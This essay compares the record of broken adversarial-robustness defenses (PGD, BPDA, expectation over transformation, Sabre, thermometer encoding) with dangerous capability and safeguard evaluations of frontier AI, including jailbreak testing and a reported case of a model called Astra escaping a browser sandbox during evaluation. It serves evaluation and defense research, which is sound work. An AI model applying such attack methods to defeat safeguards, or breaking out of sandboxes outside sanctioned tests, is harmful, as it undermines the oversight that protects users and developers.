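# What the history of broken robustness defenses teaches dangerous capability evaluators

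## What do robustness claims and capability tests have in common?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a well-known case, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the pixels. People still see the same cat, but the classifier now labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, showed this pair to AI alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini conceded that no one is going to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole in practice, but worried that models that fail this easily on cats will fail just as easily in settings that matter.

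Researchers have responded with thousands of papers on defenses, which are changes to a model or system that should make such attacks fail. Researchers who propose a defense usually support it by trying to fool the defended model themselves and reporting how often they fail.

Much of the evidence about the safety of the most advanced AI systems has the same form. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. When the answer is "no", the testers know only that they tried to get the model to do it and did not succeed.

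### Attacks and their limits

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example by two conditions. The altered image must be close to the original under some measure of distance, and the classifier must get the altered image wrong. Without the first condition the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of guacamole. A common measure of distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

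That limit is part of a threat model, which states what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they may use. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training) and knows how the defense works. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim that anyone can test: 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full white-box access. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing, because a defense that an attack breaks in ten seconds is no more robust than one it breaks in one second.

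White-box attackers mostly borrow the machinery of training. Training adjusts a model's weights to make its errors smaller. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to make the error larger. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out in a general form that becomes, for the ℓ∞ limit:

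xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(xᵢ, y) ) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, the starting point x₀ is a random image within the allowed distance of the original, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on that label. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step size, α. Proj then brings any pixel value that has passed the limit back within it. After perhaps a thousand steps, the attacker checks whether the model now gets the image wrong.

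### Tests of capabilities and safeguards

A language model by itself only produces text. To test whether it can break into a computer, testers put it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write during the task. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, for instance until it stops refusing. These steps are all part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) use a checklist that includes prompt design, scaffold construction, the proper use of external tools, and prompts that have the model reason in writing before it answers.

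OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the target as the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. To get near it, the company tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, fine-tuning comes in as well, because outsiders will be able to do it too. (The document may not stand for long: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was under way.)

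A safeguard evaluation instead tests whether refusals, filters or other protections stop misuse of a model. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes safeguards as technical measures to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A capability test removes these protections to find out what the model can do, while a safeguard test tries to defeat them. Testing a safeguard is almost the same problem as testing an image defense, with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) in place of the altered pixels.

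Companies act on the results. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on September 3 with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

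Astra's evaluators found something, but the harder case is a decision that rests on evaluators finding nothing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer could use model evaluations to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and then use it to decide whether to deploy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the argument against sabotage by a misaligned model may at first rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

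### Two inequalities

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. The number everyone wants is the accuracy under every change the threat model permits. Computing it exactly is in general intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so researchers run particular attacks and settle for a bound. Take a defense f and the set A of allowed attacks. For any one attack a in A:

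true robust accuracy of f ≤ accuracy of f under a

In a talk, Carlini described a defense from a leading security conference that scored close to 100% on a sample of images under its authors' own attack. When he changed one character of the code so that the attack followed the gradient the other way, accuracy fell to 5%.

Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the first was useless. It should also have looked odd, since the same classifier was only 92% accurate on unmodified images. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the measurable quantity a surrogate for the true risk and warn that work on defenses may improve the surrogate without reducing the true risk.

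For capabilities the sign turns around. Take a model M and the set E of allowed elicitation methods. For any one method e in E:

true capability of M ≥ score of M under e

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a benchmark of software flaws called buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% in the first tests. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

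Robustness claims and dangerous capability tests can both give false reassurance when evaluators don't search hard enough. A classifier can look robust because its accuracy stays high under weak attacks, and a model can look harmless because weak attempts to elicit a dangerous capability produce a low score.

Several weak searches can also find more together than any one of them finds alone. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 images, with no overlap. Each attack alone puts robust accuracy at 50%, yet an attacker who can pick the better attack for each image succeeds on all 100. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the most damaging attack on it before taking the average. The same method works for capabilities. If two scaffolds each solve a different half of the tasks, the model can do all of them, at least for a user who can tell which attempt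 worked, which is usually easy with a software exploit.

The first inequality applies to safeguard scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against those jailbreaks, but the refusal rate against the best jailbreak someone could devise for each of the same requests can be no higher than 91.5%.

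The capability inequality holds only if recorded successes are real, a condition that the image version meets almost automatically. A model that recalls a published answer has not shown that it could have found the answer itself. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-writing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that answers might have leaked, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too, and during it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

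Neither inequality means much until someone specifies what belongs in A or E. For images, the threat model does this. Capability reports are often vaguer, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim describes only a testing setup if it omits how the testers elicited the performance. Even when the setup is carefully described, an average score can be the wrong measure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that finding the frontier requires measuring best-case performance, with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server. A model that gives up at a CAPTCHA in an automated test may do very well if a person clicks through it for the model.

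### Refuting is easier than proving

Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker can refute a defense by demonstrating one way around it, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite number of failed attacks can show this. The problem matters in practice, since Tramèr and colleagues later got around all thirteen defenses they examined. In principle a defender can give a mathematical proof instead, and Athalye and colleagues left two defenses out of their study because those defenses came with provable guarantees.

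One success proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host machine, so they knew it could do this. If it had failed, they wouldn't have known whether the scaffold, the budget or the prompt had held it back. Barnett and Thiergart write that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's capabilities optimally. OpenAI's framework similarly treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

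A failed search has some value, which depends on how hard the searchers looked compared with the people they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart, who are skeptical of evaluations in general, grant that testers could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model, provided they are better than the attackers at drawing out what it can do. Testers have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune. These could well be enough against amateurs but might not be against a government's hackers, and if the weights leak, attackers would have nearly the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart also think current evaluations very likely miss important threats or fall short on elicitation. They see no comparable way to assess the risk from a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester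 had managed to bring out.

### Carlini's warning and Casper's correction

Carlini presented his field's history to alignment researchers as a warning of where their own field could end up. It is easy to make a language model look aligned because it refuses obviously harmful requests, but it then complies when someone rephrases them. Developers need models that behave well in the worst case, and Carlini's field had tried to achieve this for images. After more than nine thousand papers in ten years, it had made very limited progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, the best robust accuracy climbed until about 2020 and then flattened.

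Defenses are easier to test for image classifiers than for language models. A wrong label has an exact definition, and an attacker can follow a gradient toward it. No one has written down a function that equals 1 whenever a model gives dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise, and text is made of separate words and word fragments, which an attacker cannot change slightly as they can a pixel. Carlini, who asked the audience to "please learn from our mistakes", claimed to be able to check an image defense in two days but doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a language-model defense. A listener asked whether text might be easier to defend, since there is much less room to vary it. Carlini said it might be, but that no one would be able to tell.

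The talk was mostly about getting models to refuse, so it bears most directly on safeguard evaluations, but one of its arguments applies more widely. Carlini argued that adversarial search is useful even where no adversary exists, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance will not do it either. That seems right if the search is thorough. A weak search gives false reassurance, and the difficulty is telling it from a thorough one.

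Casper (2024), in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, applied the point to a capability result. OpenAI had reported that its o1 models could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. Casper, a researcher at MIT, thought the claim was clear and not misleading, but added, more pedantically, that OpenAI had identified only a minimum. Testers who only send inputs and read outputs can establish a lower bound on how bad a model's worst behavior is, but never an upper bound, so they tend to underestimate harm. Some differences between fooling a classifier and measuring a skill weaken the comparison, but both kinds of test share this tendency. Casper proposed enlarging the set E by letting testers alter the model's internal activations and fine-tune its weights, as well as change its inputs.

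## How have published defenses fared when attacked again?

Researchers have been re-attacking published image defenses since 2016. Their results show that, in this field, a report of trying and failing to fool a model was weak evidence that the model was robust. A second team usually succeeded, often with modest changes to existing attacks.

### The first breaks

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities (for example, 80% that a digit is a 7 and 20% that it is a 1) instead of a single correct label. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that this cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

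Less than a year later, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the drop to the size of the network's internal scores. Distillation had made them nearly a hundred times larger, which interfered with the standard attack. After Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes, the attack could make the network misread 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. That comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled.

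Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them. Six did much worse than their authors believed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defense, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed for an undefended network.

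### From ICLR 2018 to AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. (One of the nine proposed a way to characterize adversarial examples and was not strictly a defense.) Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design kept attackers from getting useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, always within the threat model in the original paper.

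The individual results are worse than the tally suggests. One defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one, and accuracy fell to 0%. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, fell from 46% accuracy to 9%. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80% when combined with training on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced that to 30%, less than the same training achieves without the encoding. Defense-GAN, the partial survivor, kept 55% on handwritten digits, partly by luck, because an attack that would have reduced an ideal version to 0% failed on the imperfect real one.

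Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defenses that researchers tested with adaptive attacks (attacks designed against the particular defense) rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better-tested defenses were robust, they attacked thirteen from three top conferences and broke them all. Most ended up no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Twelve of the thirteen research teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

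These attacks took expert labor, which Croce and Hein (2020) tried to avoid in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a random search that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under all four. They tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers, and robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them and 0.03 percentage points higher for the other. It was more than ten points lower for thirteen models, and more than thirty points lower for eight of those. One model for handwritten digits had a reported robust accuracy of 64.25% and scored zero under AutoAttack. In nine further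 tests, on models with a random component, accuracy was lower than reported every time, in seven cases by more than ten points.

A defense can be less robust than reported without being broken. Thirty-six of the 49 models lost ten points or less, and many lost only two or three. Their robustness had been overstated, but most of it remained when they were attacked again.

Croce and Hein recognized that a fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses, and they proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. One of the 49 models, k-Winners-Take-All, was also among the thirteen defenses studied by Tramèr and colleagues. Its reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, now lists 7.4%, a result someone obtained by running the random search thirty times.

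### Sabre and the one-character break

By 2024 the field had guidelines, a standard attack and several long lists of broken defenses. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, which filters each image before classifying it. The Sabre paper reported that the defense cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

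*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points to two results in the Sabre paper that should have alarmed reviewers. On a dataset of speech commands, the model was more accurate under attack than without one. On images, it kept about 93% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain gray square. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published checklist and screenshots of the paper. The Sabre team replied that their filter also removes noise from clean inputs, and that an attack may not find a successful change even if one exists. The first point is at least possible, but the second doesn't help much, because an attacker can make a gray square without searching for one.

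Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but a bug in the evaluation code replaced it with a crude estimate meant for filters that lack one. Carlini changed one line to restore the true gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Sabre's team accepted this and added a rounding step that the paper had not described. The new step's gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere, but changing one more line brought the attack's success rate back to 100%. In late May the team released a version with a different rounding step, and this version appeared to be 90% robust. Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and back on to score them, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

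On June 4 the defense's developers released a version without rounding, although they had earlier called rounding necessary. Attacking this version with PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini flipped the sign of the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

This is almost certainly the unnamed defense from *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the talk in which Carlini broke a defense by changing one character. The conference, the dataset and the reversed attack all match, and the talk's 5% is close to the paper's 4%.

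If so, the anecdote needs a small correction, because the minus sign broke the fourth release of the code, after three earlier breaks. Carlini argues that this release can't have produced the published results, since the paper reports 93% accuracy where the code gives 100%. Breaking the version that came with the paper took a one-line fix. None of the four releases had faced an adaptive attack from its own authors, who told Carlini that they had considered designing one to be outside the scope of the paper.

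### What held up

One approach has survived every re-evaluation so far. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right labels for the altered images. The version that Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018 looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part is the PGD attack described earlier, where δ is the change to the image and ε is the most that any pixel value can change. The outer part trains the weights to keep the resulting loss small on average.

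Athalye and colleagues could not push this model below its claimed accuracy, and listed it at 47%. Croce and Hein later got it down to 44.04%, and RobustBench still listed that figure in April 2026. Eight years of better attacks have therefore lowered its measured accuracy by about three points. The claim that survived was modest, though, because a model with 44% robust accuracy gets most images wrong under attack, even though it labels 87% of unmodified images correctly. Training on one kind of change also gives only limited protection against other kinds.

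The few claims that survived tend to come from researchers who had attacked their own models hard. Madry and colleagues had run every check for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other ICLR 2018 defense that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, also a form of adversarial training, was originally evaluated with a strong attack. Its reported accuracy was just 16% at about half the usual pixel limit, and the re-evaluation lowered that to 15%. The one model whose score AutoAttack failed to lower had already been tested against a PGD attack with 180 random restarts. These are only a handful of cases, though.

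Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. It is a proof about one model and one input: no change within a stated limit, by any attack that anyone might ever invent, can alter the label. (Some methods prove this only with high probability.) Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

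A model's true robust accuracy lies between its proven accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so when those two figures are close, the true value is known precisely. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% under attack. Accuracy is much higher for handwritten digits, where the most robust model that Croce and Hein tested had 93.32% proven and 93.96% under attack. But a certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its limit or, in general, other kinds of change, such as rotating the image. Obtaining one can also greatly reduce accuracy on unmodified images, and the CIFAR-10 model gets only 44.73% of those right. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that most certification methods either did not scale to large datasets or needed far more computing,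 and that the gap between the robustness they prove and the robustness measured under attack is usually wide.

### The record in 2026

In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a 2024 model, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The best entry from 2020 scores 65.87%. The record rose by about 22 points between Madry's model and late 2020, and by about 8 in the four years after that. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the 98 defended models in this category are still on average 12 points less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary classifier.

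Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28%, which is its score under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the 73.71% model with an added operation that removes small variations from its internal signals. The operation seemed to raise robust accuracy by about a point and a half, but when someone adapted the attack to it, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model without it. Adding the same operation to another model on the leaderboard seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adapted attack brought it down to 68.94%. This looks like a smaller version of what happened with thermometer encoding, even though defenders had learned a great deal since 2018.

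*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomized defense that uses no adversarial training, measured with the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. No independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared yet. The defense could be a real advance, but all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomized models came out below the figures originally reported, and adapted attacks have previously overturned records that depended on a standard attack.

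### How far the tallies generalize

None of these studies drew a random sample, so their results can't be turned into a failure rate for published defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Its search of a decade of papers found 1,652 that might propose a defense. Many of those are probably false positives, but the published breaks still cover only a small part of the literature.

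Re-evaluators also had their own reasons for choosing which defenses to attack. Breaking a single defense rarely counts as a research contribution, so researchers tend to collect several in one attack paper, picking those that reveal new ways to fail. Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defense to illustrate a concept, and where they expected several to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they weren't hiding survivors. But their approach filters out near-duplicates, and adversarial training, the idea that works, has the most. Carlini and colleagues note that its dozens of variants make no difference to an attacker. The many published defenses that survive therefore represent about one idea. This filtering probably explains much of the contrast between thirteen failures out of thirteen and the milder AutoAttack results, which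 include many variants of adversarial training.

The other samples have gaps too. Athalye and colleagues covered nearly all the defenses from one conference, but they left out the certified ones, which were the most likely to hold. Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain, and several authors didn't reply or had nothing to share. The samples may also make defenses look stronger than they are overall, because most of the defenses studied had impressed reviewers at top conferences, and the ones nobody attacked could well be worse. Adding up the studies' results doesn't fix these problems, because some defenses appear in more than one study.

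Schwinn and colleagues write that later evaluations eventually exposed a majority of newly proposed heuristic defenses as flawed. This is true of the re-examined defenses, at least if adversarial training counts as a single defense. Nobody knows whether it is true of the rest, and it may be too late to find out. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 distinct defense papers with public code and tried to run them. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce 46. Most of the others failed because of problems such as outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

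## How can a defense stop an attack without being robust?

A gradient attack works only if an adversarial example exists within the allowed distance and the gradient leads toward it. A robust model has no adversarial examples within that distance. Many of the broken defenses left the adversarial examples in place but made the gradient useless for finding them, so attacks failed and the models looked robust.

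*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image rarely changes which training image is most similar, so the output usually stays the same and an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for what they found in defenses at ICLR 2018, where a defense's design necessarily masks gradients. Their term excludes models that learn misleading gradients during training.

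The 2016 paper also reports a case of masking in a network trained with an early form of adversarial training, older than the version by Madry and colleagues. Attacks that used the network's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time. Attackers who could only query the network trained a substitute to imitate its answers, then computed adversarial examples on the substitute. These fooled the original network 39% of the time, even though the attackers had less information. When the training used larger changes to the inputs, the gap nearly disappeared (0.9% against 1.3%).

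### A staircase

Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is s(x) = 1 − x, where x is the brightness of one pixel, and the classifier stops answering "cat" when the score drops below 0.4. An attacker starts at x = 0.503. The slope is −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the score, and the attacker brightens it until x passes 0.6 and the label changes.

Now the defender rounds the score to the nearest hundredth, which turns the graph into a staircase. At x = 0.503 the score is 0.50, and it stays 0.50 if x moves a little either way, so the slope is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged no matter how many steps it takes. But the classifier is hardly any safer, because the brightness at which it fails has only moved from 0.6 to 0.605.

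Comparing two nearby points gets the attacker moving again. The rounded score is 0.55 at x = 0.453 and 0.45 at x = 0.553, so the estimated slope is

(0.45 − 0.55) / (0.553 − 0.453) = −1

which is the slope of the original line. The points must be far enough apart to have the edge of a step between them. Comparing 0.503 with 0.504 shows no difference at all.

Tramèr and colleagues use nearly the same example, an undefended network with finely rounded final scores, and add that an attacker could also remove the rounding. One of the thirteen defenses they broke accidentally included a similar step. It passed its scores through log(exp(y)), which mathematically returns y unchanged but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. They broke the defense by removing that step.

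Comparing points is slow for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so testing them one at a time takes thousands of model runs for a single step of the attack. A working gradient gives all 3,072 slopes at once, so attackers usually try to repair the gradient before resorting to comparing points.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients and give a remedy for each. Gradients are shattered when they are missing or wrong, either because part of the defense, like the staircase, has no usable slope or because of numerical errors. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

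Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers and computes the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the image, multiplying by each layer's slope, so one layer with zero slope makes the gradient zero for everything before it.

Many defenses place a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the defended model is f(g(x)). The preprocessor is supposed to clean the image without altering it much, so g(x) ≈ x. BPDA exploits this similarity.

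1. Run the image x through the real preprocessor to get u = g(x), then run u through the classifier and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to u. This works because f is an ordinary network.
3. The next factor should be the slope of g, which is zero or undefined. Since g(x) ≈ x, use the slope of the function that returns x itself, which is 1.
4. Treat the result as the gradient at x, take a PGD step, and start again with the new image.

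As a formula, for the current image x̂:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

If the troublesome layer sits deeper in the network, or its output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that approximates it. The attacker should do this only on the backward pass, because using the smooth function on the forward pass too means attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against PixelDefend. BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong.

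The approximation can be crude and still work. Some defenses compress each image as a JPEG, and others round its pixel values to fewer levels, which is another staircase function. Attacks on both worked even when the backward pass treated the preprocessor as if it did nothing. But when a usable gradient exists, a crude approximation can work much worse than the true gradient, as it did in Sabre's first evaluation.

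### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported raising the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. They were working from a theory that networks are easy to fool because they respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, and they wanted to break that linearity. For a pixel value x, the kth of the l ones and zeros in their encoding is

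τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the input increases, each digit jumps once from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent could not handle such inputs, so they built an attack for them called LS-PGA. The encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against LS-PGA, and adversarial training with seven steps of the attack raised this to 80%. But in their own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network, which had adversarial training but no encoding, lowered the model's accuracy to 67%. LS-PGA was probably a weak attack, since it had white-box access to the model and still did less damage than these transferred examples.

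To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function close to τ. They used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Rounding τ̂ up to a whole number gives τ. The attack uses the real encoding, τ, in the forward pass and τ̂ in the backward pass, where the slope is 1 for every entry that is 1 and 0 for every entry that is 0. For a pixel value of 0.66, the gradient is the sum of the gradients for the first six entries. This gradient is only approximate, since a tiny change to the pixel would not flip any of those six entries, but over many steps it was enough for the attack to work.

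Without adversarial training, accuracy under BPDA fell to 1% at half the usual pixel limit and to 0% at the full limit, so the encoding alone added no measurable robustness. BPDA also reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 30%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original 80% with LS-PGA, so the difference came from the attack.

Madry and colleagues' model, with adversarial training and no encoding, kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had lowered robustness by about 17 points while appearing to raise it by more than 30. LS-PGA was a weak attack, so adversarial training used images that were far from the worst possible ones, and the model never learned to handle the worst ones. Masking can do this harm even when the encoding itself is harmless, because developers use the same attack to train for robustness and to measure it.

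### Stochastic gradients and input randomization

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. An attacker who computes a gradient gets the right direction for one set of choices, but the model will make different ones next time. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to raise the average loss over the random choices. If t is a random transformation drawn from a known distribution T, then

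∇ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The attacker draws n transformations, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. The attacker only needs to know the distribution the model draws from, not what it will draw next. Sometimes a small n is enough. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it only against a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws per step and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

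*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, a defense that resizes and pads each image using one of 12,528 randomly chosen patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks.

Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on every pattern at once as impossible, because they thought it would take extremely long and might never converge. They attacked 21 fixed patterns instead. The 32.8% accuracy they reported on one standard network came from a one-step method. The iterative C&W attack, by Carlini and Wagner, left accuracy at 62.9%.

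The C&W attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns used to build the adversarial examples, but accuracy was 62.9% on freshly drawn patterns. The attack had overfitted, finding changes that worked for those 21 patterns and often for no others. When Xie and colleagues used just one pattern, the same attack left accuracy at 97.4%. Going from one pattern to 21 therefore lowered accuracy by more than 34 points, and using a few hundred might lower it further.

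EOT needs far fewer than 12,528 patterns at a time. The attacker draws a few new ones at random at every step, which is enough to estimate the average direction. Since the patterns keep changing, the attack can't overfit to any of them. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten, and they limited changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel, whereas the 32.8% came from changes of up to 10.

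Xie and colleagues correctly saw that attacking every pattern would take a lot of computation, but they wrongly thought an attacker would have to do so. An evaluator who says that a stronger test is infeasible is claiming that there is no feasible way to run it, but has usually considered only one way.

Attackers can also combine BPDA and EOT. One defense rebuilt images from small patches of clean ones, chosen partly at random, so it was random and had no usable gradient. The strongest defenses in the paper that proposed it kept over 60% accuracy in their designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues averaged BPDA gradients over the random choices and reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%.

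### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense can also be smooth and free of randomness but have so many stages that the gradient is too small or too large to be useful by the time it reaches the input. This happens when a preprocessor runs a network many times in a loop, feeding each output back in. Over 50 stages, the slopes multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵ if each is 0.5, and to about 10¹⁵ if each is 2.

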